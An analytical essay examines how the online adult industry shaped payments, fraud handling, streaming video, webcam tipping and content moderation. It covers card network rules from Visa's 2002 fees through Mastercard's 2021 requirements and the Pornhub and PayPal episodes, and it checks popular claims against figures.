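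Affiliate payments, in which a site pays others for sending it customers, more clearly began outside the adult industry. The podcast traces them to SportSource, a sports shop, in 1994. Ron Levi, who ran the adult site Cybererotica, later built a network of tens of thousands of small sites that offered free samples and linked to his paid ones. Some in the industry credit Levi with inventing the system, and the podcast suggests that Amazon copied him. Levi may have had the larger network, but Amazon was paying its affiliates a commission on sales in 1996, and the podcast dates Levi's own move to paying for results to 1997.

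Card companies gave adult sites little help with fraud, so the sites had to develop their own ways to spot it, such as flagging customers with free email addresses and comparing a card's billing address with the location of the customer's computer. But Gordon was selling a similar service to television marketers, and PayPal wrote its own software, which tracked suspicious patterns across accounts. Fraud had cost PayPal $5.7 million in four months of 2000, and any large online payment business would have faced the same problem.

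### What a chargeback costs

Chargebacks set adult sites apart from other online sellers. A customer might deny a charge to hide it from his wife, which the card industry calls "friendly fraud". Estimates of how often this happened vary. *Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) cites research putting the rate below 1 per cent for a low-risk business and as high as 4 per cent for adult merchants. In American Banker's podcast *X Rated Perils*, the head of the billing firm Epoch claims a rate of about 0.5 per cent, but the podcast also reports that some sites saw 10 to 20 per cent.

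Suppose a site makes 1,000 charges of $20, and each time a customer disputes one, it loses the sale and pays a $20 penalty. Namaste, a merchant, reported in a post on a webmasters' forum that American Express charged that penalty (*Amex discontinuation*, 2003).

| Share of charges disputed | Chargebacks | Cost to the site | Share of sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Epoch's claim) | 5 | $200 | 1% |
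| 1% (upper end for low-risk businesses) | 10 | $400 | 2% |
| 4% (high estimate for adult sites) | 40 | $1,600 | 8% |
| 20% (the podcast's highest figure) | 200 | $8,000 | 40% |

An adult site could survive even the worst of these, because another copy of a picture costs almost nothing. A shop that bought CDs for $15 and sold them for $20 would make $5,000 on 1,000 sales before disputes. It would lose a third of that profit at 4 per cent and lose money at 20 per cent. Adult sites therefore had less reason than other sellers to prevent disputes, but banks still had to process them and pay if a site closed.

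The highest chargeback rates can't have been normal. MasterCard fined PayPal's card processor $313,600 over chargebacks in the second half of 2000, when PayPal's losses from fraud and disputes peaked at 1.2 per cent of payments. A site with a chargeback rate of 10 per cent could probably keep taking cards only by sharing a merchant account, a service that was a large part of what billing firms sold. If that site joined twenty others of the same size with rates of 0.5 per cent, the group's rate would be just under 1 per cent.

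Embarrassed husbands caused only some of the disputes, and part of the industry's reputation came from how sites charged rather than what they sold. Martin Elliott, Visa's director of corporate risk, said some sites offered free trials and made it hard to cancel, while adult sites that charged for each use had few disputes. Some operators were thieves. The FTC won a $37.5 million verdict against an adult operation that had obtained more than 3 million card numbers from a bank and billed people for visits they had never made, including thousands who did not own a computer.

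### How the card companies responded

American Express stopped accepting charges from adult websites in May 2000, according to Consumer Watchdog. The podcast, a later account, puts this in the late 1990s. Daniels, in *Amex says no to cyber porn*, quotes a spokesman who said the company had spent more than a year working with merchants without reducing disputes. American Express could end the business on its own because it dealt directly with sellers, while Visa and MasterCard worked through banks.

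Visa and MasterCard continued to accept adult sites but made them easier to trace. Before late 2002, Visa often knew only the billing firm, not the sites it billed for. Visa's new rules required each site to register its address and main owners. Visa also charged the site's bank $500 at the start and $250 a year, which the bank would normally pass on. American Banker's *Visa, MC Tighten Their Internet Merchant Rules* adds that only banks with at least $100 million in core capital could work with billing firms, and that these firms could no longer process payments for one another.

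The fees hit small sites hardest. The head of iBill said most sites used two billing firms in case one failed, so they probably paid the fees twice, a total of $1,500 in the first year. eWeek estimated that 100,000 sites shared revenue of $1.75 billion a year, an average of $17,500 each, and the fees would have taken almost 9 per cent of that. For Danni's Hard Drive they would have taken 0.03 per cent of revenue. A lawyer who worked with the industry said the costs were driving the smaller sites off the internet.

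InterCept, a payment company, bought iBill for $112 million in April 2002. According to American Banker's *X Rated Rules Bite a Merchant Processor* (2003), InterCept admitted the next January that up to 90 per cent of iBill's business came from adult sites and that the new rules had hurt its earnings. InterCept's share price fell from $18.51 to $7 within days.

The claim about rules holds up well here, because Visa wrote these requirements with adult sites in mind. But the card networks filed adult sites under an existing code for high-risk businesses that customers paid by telephone, so their idea of a risky merchant seems to date back to those businesses.

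### PayPal's early customers

A company profile, *PayPal Inc*, says that in 2001 PayPal was building a strong presence among users of adult sites and online gambling. PayPal's prospectus supports only the gambling claim.

| | 2001 | January to March 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | $3.52 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Share from online auctions | 66.9% | 60.9% |
| Share to "higher risk" accounts, mainly gambling | 3.9% | 8.0% |
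| Share sent as subscriptions | not given | 0.3% |

PayPal launched in October 1999, when its 24 employees sent money to their friends. It had passed a million users by April 2000, helped by bonuses of $5 to $10 for each new customer. Its main business then came from sellers on the auction site eBay. Like many pornographers, these sellers had no merchant accounts, but they sold household goods and collectibles.

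PayPal added subscriptions in 2001 and thought they might attract adult sites, though it couldn't tell how many of the payments were for adult material. Subscriptions of every kind came to about $4.4 million in early 2002, or roughly $18 million a year, which is less than Internet Entertainment Group alone took in during 1997. Some adult sellers must have taken single payments instead, so PayPal's adult business could have been larger than its subscription total. But PayPal warned investors at length about its dependence on eBay and the legal risks of gambling, and it would probably have done the same for pornography if much of its income had come from adult sites.

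PayPal already knew how much depended on the card networks. In the February filing for its first share sale, PayPal (2002) disclosed that MasterCard had threatened in late 2000 to drop it unless it immediately changed some of its practices.

### Why PayPal left

eBay agreed to buy PayPal in July 2002 and said it would close the gambling business. The next spring it turned to adult sales. At first the ban covered only sales outside eBay, as Techdirt's *PayPal Tightens Transaction Reins* (2003) pointed out on 26 March. The final version covered eBay as well. PayPal would stop handling downloads and streaming video on 12 May and all other adult items on 12 June, according to InternetNews' *Buy-it-Now With PayPal (Except for Adult Stuff)* (2003).

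The company blamed fraud. A spokesman, Kevin Pursglove, said in TechTV's *PayPal Dumps Porn Next Week* that adult material was the one category that always brought extra costs, including chargebacks. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, found this suspicious because the margins were so high, and thought eBay had decided it did not want the business. The early exemption for eBay's own sales gives her view some support. But eBay sold no pornographic downloads, and buyers find it harder to deny ordering goods sent by post, so fraud could also explain the exemption.

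Legal trouble over gambling probably made eBay more cautious, but it did not directly cause the adult ban. According to InternetNews' *PayPal's Hands Are Clean, Business Still Booming*, a federal prosecutor wrote to eBay on 28 March, two days after Techdirt reported the ban, to say that PayPal had broken the Patriot Act by carrying gambling money.

The card networks' new rules may better explain PayPal's decision. They applied to sites selling content over a network, the category PayPal dropped first. To keep them, PayPal would probably have had to register each seller and pay the fees, and those sellers seem to have been a small part of its business.

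The ban applied to sellers regardless of their chargeback record. Shar Rednour, who ran S.I.R. Video in San Francisco, said her company had never had a chargeback in a year of using PayPal. A merchant account would have cost too much, so she planned to stop selling from her website and supply only wholesalers.

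## Adult sites and the development of online video

PayPal's 2003 ban on adult sales applied first to downloads and streaming video, which adult sites had by then been selling for years. Streaming video starts playing before the whole file has arrived. The publisher of *The Erotic Engine* credits pornography with the streaming software that news broadcasters came to rely on.

### What streaming requires

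Raw video is far too big for a telephone line. A picture of 160 by 120 pixels, little bigger than a postage stamp on a 1990s screen, takes 460,800 bits if each pixel has 24 bits of colour. Fifteen such pictures a second take about 6.9 million bits. A typical home modem in 1997 received 28,800 bits a second, so software had to compress the video to about 1/240 of its size. It did this mainly by sending only what had changed from one picture to the next and by dropping fine detail.

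The viewer needed a matching program, the player, to rebuild the pictures. The player stored a few seconds of video in advance so that a short delay on the line did not interrupt playback.

A site selling video needed servers that could send each viewer a separate copy. A thousand viewers at modem speed would need almost 29 million bits a second. Video sent across many networks often arrives late or incomplete, so large sites later kept copies on servers close to their viewers. Until broadband spread, the main limit was the slow line into the viewer's home.

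### Who built the parts

| Date | Development | Who made it | Adult trade's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Start of CU-SeeMe, live video between computers | Cornell University | Heavy sexual use from about 1994 |
| 1994 | A simple streaming system | Red Light District, a Dutch adult site | Inventor |
| 1995 | RealAudio | RealNetworks | No sign of any |
| March 1996 | H.263, compression for slow lines | International Telecommunication Union | No sign of any |
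| November 1996 | Live video without a separate player | Internet Entertainment Group | Inventor |
| February 1997 | RealPlayer with video | RealNetworks | Early users |
| 1998 | Akamai's network of servers | Researchers from MIT | Possible customers from 2001 |
| 2002 | Video in the Flash player | Macromedia | No sign of any |
| 2005 | YouTube | Three former PayPal employees | Imitators |

The broadcasters did not get their software from pornographers. A former Microsoft executive founded RealNetworks, which began with radio. By October 1997, according to Koplowitz's column *Streaming Video* (1997), 400 radio stations used its audio software and more than 1,000 sites used its video software, including CBS, ABC and ESPN. CBS News also used a rival player, VDOLive. Adult sites offering pay-per-view shows were in the same market, as were NASA, record companies and a Baptist church in Little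 Rock.

Compression has a similar history. *Internet TV with CU-SeeMe* reproduces a June 1992 message in which Dick Cogger of Cornell told a colleague, Tim Dorcey, that they should get video conferencing working on Macintosh computers "as soon as possible". The body that sets telephone standards issued the H.263 compression standard, which Packetizer's *A history of video conferencing (VC) technology* dates to March 1996. Macromedia used a version of it to add video to Flash, a program that most browsers already had for showing animations. YouTube then used Flash, so most of its viewers had nothing new to install.

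Red Light District's system is the best evidence of an early invention by the adult industry. If the Internet History Podcast has the date right, it came a year before RealAudio. But Cornell was already sending live video over the internet, and no later product seems to have developed from the Dutch system. At least two adult companies other than Cybererotica were showing live video by early 1996, so the podcast is wrong to repeat the industry's belief that Cybererotica's Ron Levi developed modern live video feeds in May 1997.

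One of them was Internet Entertainment Group (IEG), which Seth Warshavsky ran from Seattle. At first its customers had to download a player called StreamWorks, close their browser, install the program and start again. Warshavsky thought many gave up. His programmers took about a month to write software that sent the video straight to the customer's computer, and *Sex Sells* (Rose 1997) reports that income from live video then rose by 30 per cent. The subscription site Danni's Hard Drive also had its own video product, DanniVision. The podcast describes other adult sites whose compressed clips played inside an ordinary web page in the mid-1990s, when most mainstream sites still asked visitors to install a player.

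These companies had found the right problem, since Flash later succeeded largely by removing the same nuisance, but there is no sign that Macromedia learned from them. Bennahum, a Wired writer, told CBS News that pornographers' inventions would "eventually filter out into the mainstream". IEG, however, licensed its live video mostly to other adult sites, and it collapsed under lawsuits a few years later.

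Of all the parts of online video, adult firms contributed least to the servers. Akamai grew out of research at MIT on congestion, and its first big tests, in March 1999, were coverage of a college basketball tournament and a Star Wars trailer. It turned to pornographers when other business dried up. In March 2001 co-founder Danny Lewin met fifteen representatives of the adult industry and told them their industry was a market "we can't afford to ignore". Akamai's network already existed, so adult firms could at most have helped pay to keep it running.

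Adult sites' own technical setups were often basic. In the talk *Succumbing to the Dark Side of the Force*, Klein (1998), who ran several such sites, explained how to divide a busy site's visitors among several machines and added that few adult servers did this. He believed the sex trade had driven major advances in software, but his slides give no examples.

### Live shows by the minute

Adult firms have a much better claim to paid live video. The money and the method both came from telephone sex. In September 1995 the Federal Communications Commission issued an advisory against a long-distance billing system that the sex lines depended on. Warshavsky, whose phone business took in $60 million that year, looked for something else. He found Sizzle, a site that showed live video from a strip club in Vancouver. He flew there to propose a joint venture with Starnet, which owned the site, and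 copied the idea when the talks failed.

| Company | Live video began | Price | How the video travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starnet, Vancouver | By the end of 1995 | Not known | Internet |
| IEG, Seattle | Early 1996 | $49.95 for half an hour, or $1.67 a minute | Internet |
| Club XTC, near Denver | 1996 | $4.99 a minute | Direct call to the company's computers |
| Virtual Dreams | Mid-1990s | Probably about $5.99 a minute | Internet |

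Starnet has the earliest reliable date, though Red Light District may have been earlier. The price probably depended on whether customers shared a performer. IEG's women performed on four sets in a loft, and anyone who had paid could watch and phone in to speak to them. The more expensive sites sold something closer to a private session, in which customers typed instructions and the performer or a colleague typed back.

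Viewers paid by card, as they had on live sex lines. According to Westword's *You Show Me Your Modem …*, Club XTC took about three minutes to check a new customer's details, and on a busy day it sold more than 2,000 minutes, worth about $10,000. A performer at IEG told Rose that more men asked her to wave than to undress, to make sure the show was live.

The Village Voice found the picture impossible to see half the time and what sound there was garbled, but it still expected Virtual Dreams to take more than $12 million that year, around 1997. Coopersmith's figure for the company's profit, $700,000 a month, would be 70 per cent of that, which is possible. At $5.99 a minute, $12 million would have meant selling about two million minutes, an average of four customers at any moment. Keeping twelve performers on duty around the clock would have cost about $2.6 million a year at the $50,000 salary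 the newspaper mentions, out of the $3.6 million left for all costs. The revenue and profit figures may also come from different years.

If Virtual Dreams really put half its profit into technology, it was spending $4.2 million a year, a large sum for a small company and more than the roughly $3 million that Warshavsky said he had put into all of IEG's sites. It is unclear what the company got for the money, and no one outside it is known to have used the results.

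IEG's audience was small too. Live video brought in 40 per cent of its $20 million in 1997. At $49.95 per half-hour session, that would be about 160,000 sessions, or an average of nine paying viewers at a time. When Rose visited in the early afternoon, nobody was watching and the site was showing recordings. IEG learned how to charge for video, but with so few viewers at such high prices, it had little need for a delivery network like Akamai's and did not learn how to send video to millions.

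Some of these companies hardly used the internet. Club XTC's customers downloaded its software from the web, but the video came over a direct telephone connection between two modems. Tiezzi, a vice president of Internet Video Group, advertised a similar service with toll-free numbers and more than fifteen frames a second. These firms' experience would have been of limited use to anyone trying to stream video over the public internet.

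### Too many early users of one kind

Other people used free video software for sex, without any company selling it to them. Salon's *Microsoft.orgy* (1998) describes how this happened with CU-SeeMe and then Microsoft's NetMeeting. CU-SeeMe users met on shared servers called reflectors, which sent everyone's pictures to everyone else. Reflectors with a lot of nudity became so popular that they crashed or their administrators closed them, and users moved to another. NetMeeting avoided this overload by offering only a directory of who was online, so that each pair of users connected directly. Microsoft had added the directory as an afterthought, to help people find one another, and had not expected them to use it for sex.

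Dorcey thought these enthusiasts were holding the medium back. So many early users wanted sex that the atmosphere was "unappealing to the general population", which kept away the ordinary users who might have made them less prominent. One businessman complained that strangers interrupted his NetMeeting demonstrations with lewd calls, and one family stopped using the program. Microsoft's product manager replied that most users were not exhibitionists and that the complaints reached him mainly through reporters. He may have been right, but he had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

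Microsoft had distributed 50 million free copies of NetMeeting, so the program didn't depend on people who used it for sex to spread. Early buyers can speed up adoption when they pay for something that others will want, but here newcomers came across the early users themselves when they logged on. Two competitors, ICUII and iVisit, dealt with this problem by giving the sexual users separate rooms.

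### How much of the traffic was pornography?

The popular figures for pornography's share of the internet mostly measure something other than traffic.

| Share | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 83.5% | Pictures in Usenet discussion groups, 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon student, Marty Rimm, whose study Time put on its cover |
| 30% | American online households visiting an adult site in a month, 1997 | Media Metrix, a research firm |
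| Half | Searches on AltaVista, 2000 | The head of Private, a pornography company that was sponsoring AltaVista's adult searches |
| A quarter | All search requests, 2003 | Internet Filter Review, which promotes filtering software |
| 12% | Websites, 2012 | Unknown |

The first of these has probably done the most to create the impression that pornography filled the early internet. Time's own article also reported that pornographic pictures made up about 3 per cent of Usenet messages, and that Usenet accounted for 11.5 per cent of internet traffic. Pictures are larger than text, so they made up well over 3 per cent of Usenet's traffic, but even if they had filled all of it, they could not have exceeded 11.5 per cent of internet traffic.

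IEG's capacity allows a rough check on adult sites' share of internet traffic. Its two main lines could each carry about 45 million bits a second, or 29 terabytes a month between them if they ran full day and night. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that American internet backbones carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997, so IEG accounted for at most about 1 per cent. For adult sites to make up half of all traffic, 43 to 69 companies would have had to send as much. One operator told Rose that fewer than a dozen adult sites took in more than $5,000 a day. Free picture sites complicate this comparison because they drew many visitors and earned little, but a share of several per cent seems more likely than half.

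The Media Metrix figure is the most useful of the five for judging demand for faster connections. If three in ten online households looked at adult sites every month, some of them must have wanted broadband partly for that reason. The podcast goes further, suggesting that the push for broadband would have been less urgent without pornography because hardly anyone was trying to download Hollywood films around 2000. But it leaves out music, which tens of millions of people were downloading through Napster by early 2001. Music alone gave households a reason to want a faster line, so pornography probably added to the demand for broadband without being essential to it.

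### After YouTube

YouTube opened in 2005 and banned pornography. Sites such as YouPorn and RedTube soon copied its format, letting anyone upload a video and watch without paying. People had traded pornography online long before that. Some bulletin boards of the early 1990s let users download four bytes for every byte they uploaded, and the collections built this way were largely pornographic. YouTube had no such rule, and its founders had little need of the boards as a model.

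The free sites hurt the companies that sold recordings. Sales of adult DVDs fell by 15 per cent in 2006, the first drop on record, and the head of Vivid said they fell by 80 per cent over the five years to 2014. Estimates of the whole industry's revenue don't help measure the damage, because the podcast's worldwide figure for 2006 and the one an academic gave Gaudiosi (2015) for 2014 are both $97 billion. Some pornographers also ran free sites. The production company Brazzers reportedly started several of the largest and used them to advertise its own films.

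Live shows held up better. An executive told Gaudiosi that free videos had brought more users to webcam sites and taught the business that "you have to give users free content to keep them coming back". He was speaking for his own industry, but the explanation makes sense because people can copy a recording but not a performer who answers them.

### Tips and private sessions

On MyFreeCams, a webcam site that opened in 2004, anyone could enter a performer's room free, and viewers bought tokens to tip her or to pay for a private show. Mainstream livestreaming services later adopted similar payments. The Korean service AfreecaTV began selling "star balloons", which viewers gave to broadcasters, in about 2007. Viewers of Twitch, the video game streaming service, sent money to players through PayPal for years before Twitch introduced its own tipping currency, Bits, in 2016. YouTube began selling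 highlighted chat messages in 2017.

Given the dates, Twitch could have copied adult sites, but there is no good evidence that it did. Twitch grew out of Justin.tv, where in 2007 Justin Kan broadcast his daily life from a camera on his cap. The closest forerunner of Justin.tv was JenniCam, on which Jennifer Ringley had let people watch her at home, eventually for a fee. Tipping performers is also an old habit that did not have to come from pornography. Players on Twitch were taking money through a general payment service before the company offered them a way to do it, so tipping there looks more like a separate discovery.

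In one documented case, Warshavsky extended paid private sessions beyond pornography. In summer 1997 IEG opened the Psychic Zone, which charged $49.95 for half an hour with a psychic on live video, the same price as a strip show. Telephone companies had carried psychics and sex lines side by side for years, so this was a small step. Twitch and YouTube adopted tipping but have never made private sessions a regular part of their business.

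## Content moderation on adult sites and the card networks' rules

YouTube banned pornography when it opened in 2005. Enforcing such a ban takes content moderation, which means checking, removing or restricting what users post. Companies came under separate pressures to moderate from advertisers, from the law on child abuse images and from payment intermediaries, the banks and card networks that handle payments between buyers and sellers. Some popular accounts conflate these pressures when they credit pornography with forcing companies to invent content moderation.

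The computer scientist Farid (2019) told Congress in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* that Facebook and YouTube ban legal pornography because it would otherwise fill their services and drive advertisers away. He thought they removed it fairly well. Pornography therefore gave these companies a reason to moderate, but they did it for advertisers and the many ordinary users who wanted to avoid it, and advertising paid for the work.

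Images of child sexual abuse are a separate matter, because they are illegal to make, share or own. Payment intermediaries have mostly put pressure on the adult sites themselves. France Télécom did this in 1988, when its contracts made chat companies monitor the public parts of their services, and the card networks did the same from 2020.

### PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known child abuse images, is the clearest test of whether the adult industry funded moderation tools. Most programs that look for copies turn each file into a short code, called a hash, and search for identical codes. But resizing a picture or saving it in another format produces a completely different hash. Microsoft (2009) describes PhotoDNA as using "robust hashing", in which a slightly altered picture can still match.

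According to Thorn's *PhotoDNA leads fight against child sex abuse imagery*, PhotoDNA converts a picture to shades of grey, lays a grid over it and gives each small square a number. Suppose a simplified grid has only four squares, with values of 200, 50, 120 and 90. A smaller copy of the same picture might give 199, 51, 121 and 90, a total difference of 3, while an unrelated picture might differ by several hundred. The software can then count any picture below some small difference as a copy.

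The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, supplies the hashes of known images. An online service compares each upload with that list, and removes and reports any match. In 2019 Farid put the expected error rate at about one in 50 billion. If that means one error per 50 billion uploads, a service receiving a billion pictures a day would wrongly flag one about every 50 days. If it means one per 50 billion comparisons with listed images, mistakes would be more common. Farid contrasted this with a Facebook system that could tell broccoli from marijuana 91 per cent of the time, and so would make 90 million mistakes a day on the same volume. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the difference in error rates shows why companies began with matching.

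PhotoDNA recognises only previously identified images. Farid later explained that finding every abuse image was not technically feasible at the time, so he and Microsoft aimed to stop people sharing the known ones.

Microsoft bore the cost of PhotoDNA. Its research division created the underlying technology, Farid helped develop it at Dartmouth College, and the company donated it to NCMEC in December 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2011, according to The Next Web's *Facebook combats child pornography with Microsoft's PhotoDNA* (2011). Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013) lists Google and Twitter among the companies using it or planning to.

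Government and child protection groups applied the pressure. In 2003 the American attorney general, John Ashcroft, met with technology executives and asked them to propose a solution. Farid says they did nothing for five years because they feared that success would leave them no excuse for ignoring other abuses. That is his interpretation of their motives, and he was arguing for tougher rules, but his team took only about a year to build and deploy a working system once Microsoft asked for one.

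There is no sign that adult companies paid for PhotoDNA or asked for it. By 2018 PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95 per cent of the nearly 18 million reports to NCMEC's tip line, and most such reports came from Facebook's messaging services. The infrastructure claim therefore does not hold for PhotoDNA. Pornhub said it used fingerprinting to stop people re-uploading child abuse videos, but the FTC alleges that the technology did not work properly for four years.

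Matching uploads against a list of known images works well for child abuse images because they are illegal wherever they appear. A video of adults may be lawful or a serious wrong, depending on whether everyone in it agreed to its release. Software can't determine that from the video, so a site has to collect documents showing consent. Most adult sites that took uploads from the public had little reason to do so.

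### Pornhub in December 2020

Until December 2020, anyone could upload a video to Pornhub, the best-known free pornography site. Its owner, then called MindGeek and now Aylo, sold advertising on its free sites and subscriptions to its paid ones. More videos brought in more visitors, and checking the videos would have cost money.

Campaigners tried to put pressure on the site through its payment companies. *Anti-Porn Groups Target Websites' Ability to Accept Credit Card Payments* (Brown, 2020) describes a letter sent that May, which asked ten card companies to stop serving pornography sites. In an earlier case, Visa and Mastercard suspended services to Backpage, a classified advertising site, after an Illinois sheriff, Tom Dart, threatened card companies that did business with it. A court later found Dart's threats unconstitutional, but the constitutional limit on sheriffs doesn't apply to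 campaign groups.

On 4 December 2020 Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist, published an investigation of abuse videos on Pornhub. Within two days Mastercard was investigating (Marcus, *Mastercard to investigate claims of child abuse on Pornhub*, 2020). On 10 December Visa and Mastercard blocked the use of their cards on the site (Fortune, *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020). Mastercard said its inquiry had "confirmed violations" of its standards.

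Four days later Pornhub took down every video that had not come from an official partner or from the Model Program, through which verified performers sold their own work. BuzzFeed News reported that the number of searchable videos fell from 13.5 million on Sunday night to 2.9 million on Monday afternoon. The company also limited downloads.

The effects of the column and the card networks are hard to separate, since Mastercard acted because of the column. But *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025), which accompanied an FTC settlement with Aylo, gives good evidence that payments mattered. The three commissioners say Aylo began auditing its sites after Visa and Mastercard threatened to leave and impose large fines. It suspended channels that carried abuse material, then restored most of them once the threat had passed. It banned only five of the 35 channels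 that one audit had identified. Aylo settled these allegations and no court has tested them at trial, but they are what one would expect if the company was responding to the card networks' threat.

The withdrawal first hurt verified performers, who were the wrong target. Beebe cites the sociologist Angela Jones, who points out that only verified performers' videos were already earning money for their uploaders on Pornhub. Unverified uploads earned money through advertising, which the networks did not cut off until August 2022, when Mastercard (2022) told banks to stop serving Aylo's advertising business, TrafficJunky.

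Beebe also repeats an estimate that up to 250,000 performers lost thousands of dollars a month, which can't be right. Even at $1,000 a month each, the loss would be $3 billion a year, nearly three times the ACLU's figure of $1.1 billion for the annual revenue of the whole American adult industry. Some performers probably lost that much, but most must have lost far less.

According to the FTC, Pornhub reviewed a flagged video only after more than fifteen users had complained, and so built up a backlog of more than 700,000. When it checked 70,000 of these, 30 per cent, or about 21,000, turned out to be child abuse material. Jones and others argue that the problem on Pornhub was tiny, because a British monitoring body had found only 118 abuse videos there in three years, but outside monitors evidently saw a very small part of what was there.

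### Mastercard's rules, clause by clause

Mastercard turned its one-off decision into general rules on 14 April 2021, and they took effect on 15 October. Writing for the company in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, Verdeschi (2021) explained that anyone with a phone and a Wi-Fi connection could now upload a video.

Mastercard has no direct contract with most websites, so its rules bind the acquirer, the bank or processor that connects a seller to the network. The acquirer must register each adult site and certify that the site meets the conditions. Acquirers still file the sales under codes for telemarketing and video rental, a practice that began decades ago with telephone sex lines. The table follows the text in AdultBizLaw's *Mastercard's New Rules* (2021), which Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) repeats almost word for word. The first four rows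 apply only to sites that carry other people's uploads or live streams.

| Clause | What Mastercard requires | What a site needs to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Written agreement | Each uploader must keep written consent from everyone shown, covering being filmed, publication and (where allowed) downloads, and must check their age and identity | Contracts, and a way to call for the records |
| Verified uploaders | Only people whose government identity document the site has checked may upload, and the document must belong to them | An identity check, usually from an outside company |
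| Review before publication | The site must review every upload first | Moderators, software or both |
| Live video | The site must be able to watch streams as they happen and remove them | Live monitoring on a platform it fully controls |
| Marketing and search | Nothing may suggest child abuse or a lack of consent | Filters on titles and search terms |
| Complaints | The site must settle each one within seven business days and remove illegal content at once | A reporting form and staff to answer it |
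| Appeals | Anyone shown may ask for removal. If the site disputes that their consent is void in law, a neutral body decides at the site's expense | Retrievable consent records and an outside arbiter |
| Monthly reports | The site must list flagged content, complaints and what it did about them | A log of moderation decisions |
| Trafficking | The site must have effective policies against it | Written rules and enforcement |
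| Inspection | Mastercard may ask for up to seven days' access behind the paywall | Temporary accounts |

Federal law already required producers of sexually explicit material to keep records of performers' ages. The FTC alleges, though, that on many of its sites Aylo didn't ask for these records for users' uploads until the end of 2020. The new requirements were the review of every upload, the consent records and the deadlines.

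In early 2025 Mastercard charged acquirers $500 a year for each registered seller. Mastercard's *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025) doubled that fee from May 2026 in the United States and many other countries, and added 2 cents and 0.1 per cent on every transaction from June. For a site with 100 subscribers paying $10 a month, the new charges come to about $1,036 a year, or 8.6 per cent of its revenue. A site with 27,000 members paying $20 a month would owe about $14,000, or 0.2 per cent. Each acquirer must also pay $50,000 a year for a licence, which works out to $100 per seller if it has 500 sellers and $5,000 if it has ten. If acquirers pass these costs on, as they probably will, the rules favour big sites and specialised processors, as Visa's fees did in 2002.

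### How the sites responded

Adult sites built much of what the table describes, but some of it for reasons other than the 2021 rules. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) presents Pornhub's use of facial recognition as a response to those rules, but the press reports it cites date from February 2021, two months before the rules were announced. Pornhub was probably reacting to the loss of its card payments.

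The video seller iWantClips installed an artificial intelligence system to screen uploads, which it said Mastercard had recommended. The system flagged kitchen knives and decks of cards, and it mistook mirror reflections and costume changes for additional performers who had not shown identification. iWantClips and clips4sale also took down many older videos for review, although the rules formally applied only to material created or uploaded after 15 October. AVN Stars, a subscription site, stopped charging for content about two months after the rules took effect and then announced that it would close.

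The most prominent reaction came from OnlyFans, where performers sell subscriptions to their own pages. In August 2021 it announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October, two weeks before Mastercard's rules were due to begin. After a public outcry, it dropped the plan within days.

The ACLU takes OnlyFans's announced ban on adult content as a sign that sites found it easier to remove such content than to comply with the card networks' rules. The timing fits, but Tim Stokely, then the company's chief executive, blamed banks. The rules did not change between the announcement and the reversal, so OnlyFans must have thought it could operate under them. The episode shows how much a site depends on its banks, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the rules. The announcement cost performers money even though the ban never took effect. One said that half her subscribers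 left and that many still did not trust the site.

### Objections and replies

The ACLU and 22 other groups asked the FTC in August 2023 to investigate Mastercard's rules as an unfair business practice. Their main complaint is that Mastercard never defined the content it prohibited. The rules ban content that is "illegal or otherwise violates the Standards", without giving examples or specifying which country's law applies. They also forbid marketing that gives the impression of illegal acts. Sites that feared losing card payments therefore also removed lawful role play and fetish videos.

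They also argue that human reviewers cannot check every upload, so the rules push sites towards software that can't tell acting from abuse. Mastercard has a commercial interest here, since it sells identity checks.

To show harm, the complaint relies on a survey of 105 online performers by the researcher Valerie Webber. Ninety per cent reported at least one bad effect, and 75 per cent noticed a fall in sales. Of those, more than half (about 40 people) lost at least half their monthly income. Performers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and sales may have been falling anyway as people spent less time at home after the first years of the pandemic. The survey is good evidence that the rules hurt some performers badly, but it can't show how many.

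Performers and sites can't easily avoid Mastercard's rules. The ACLU puts Mastercard's share of American card payments at about a quarter, and AdultBizLaw guessed that a typical site would lose roughly half its membership revenue if it stopped taking Mastercard. Switching to Visa would not help, because it issued similar rules for user-uploaded adult content in 2023, according to Melon Farmers (2023), a campaigning website.

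Beebe argues more broadly that payment companies regulate sex work more effectively than governments do, and without answering to voters. Prostitution has been legal in New Zealand since 2003, yet the owner of one of the country's largest escort agencies could not find a local bank that would accept her as a customer. Banks in the United States have closed pornographic performers' personal accounts without a clear explanation. Beebe attributes some of this to newer payment services, which promise the banks behind them a pool of low-risk customers and so have no reason to accept a risky one at a higher price.

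This objection seems stronger against refusing service altogether, as PayPal did in 2003, than against Mastercard's rules, because a site that meets the rules can keep taking cards. But meeting them requires money and staff, so an independent performer will usually have to work through a large site, which takes a share of her income and can close her account.

Mastercard says it allows all lawful purchases and only requires sellers to keep unlawful ones off the network. Campaigners against abuse welcomed the rules, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation praised them within two days (Catholic News Agency, 2021). The ACLU points out that Mastercard has published no evidence that the rules reduced illegal content. The lack of evidence matters because the harm to performers is at least partly documented.

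The Pornhub case is the best answer to the ACLU because, by the FTC's account, the threat of losing card payments achieved a lot after years of complaints from victims had achieved little. The case supports the card networks' 2020 withdrawal better than their 2021 rules, which also apply to sites with no record of abuse.

The ACLU suggests instead the kind of matching that Meta uses to detect known child abuse images. This would spare performers the false alarms, but it would miss new videos and would catch a video posted without consent only after someone had reported it. Whether the rules do more good than harm depends largely on how many such videos the checks stop, and only the sites and their banks have that information.

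### Beyond adult sites

In July 2025, two general video game stores restricted adult games, and both cited the demands of payment companies. Valve removed some adult games from Steam, its online store, and itch.io, a store for independent developers, hid its adult games from search results. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had been urging payment companies to act against games about rape and incest.

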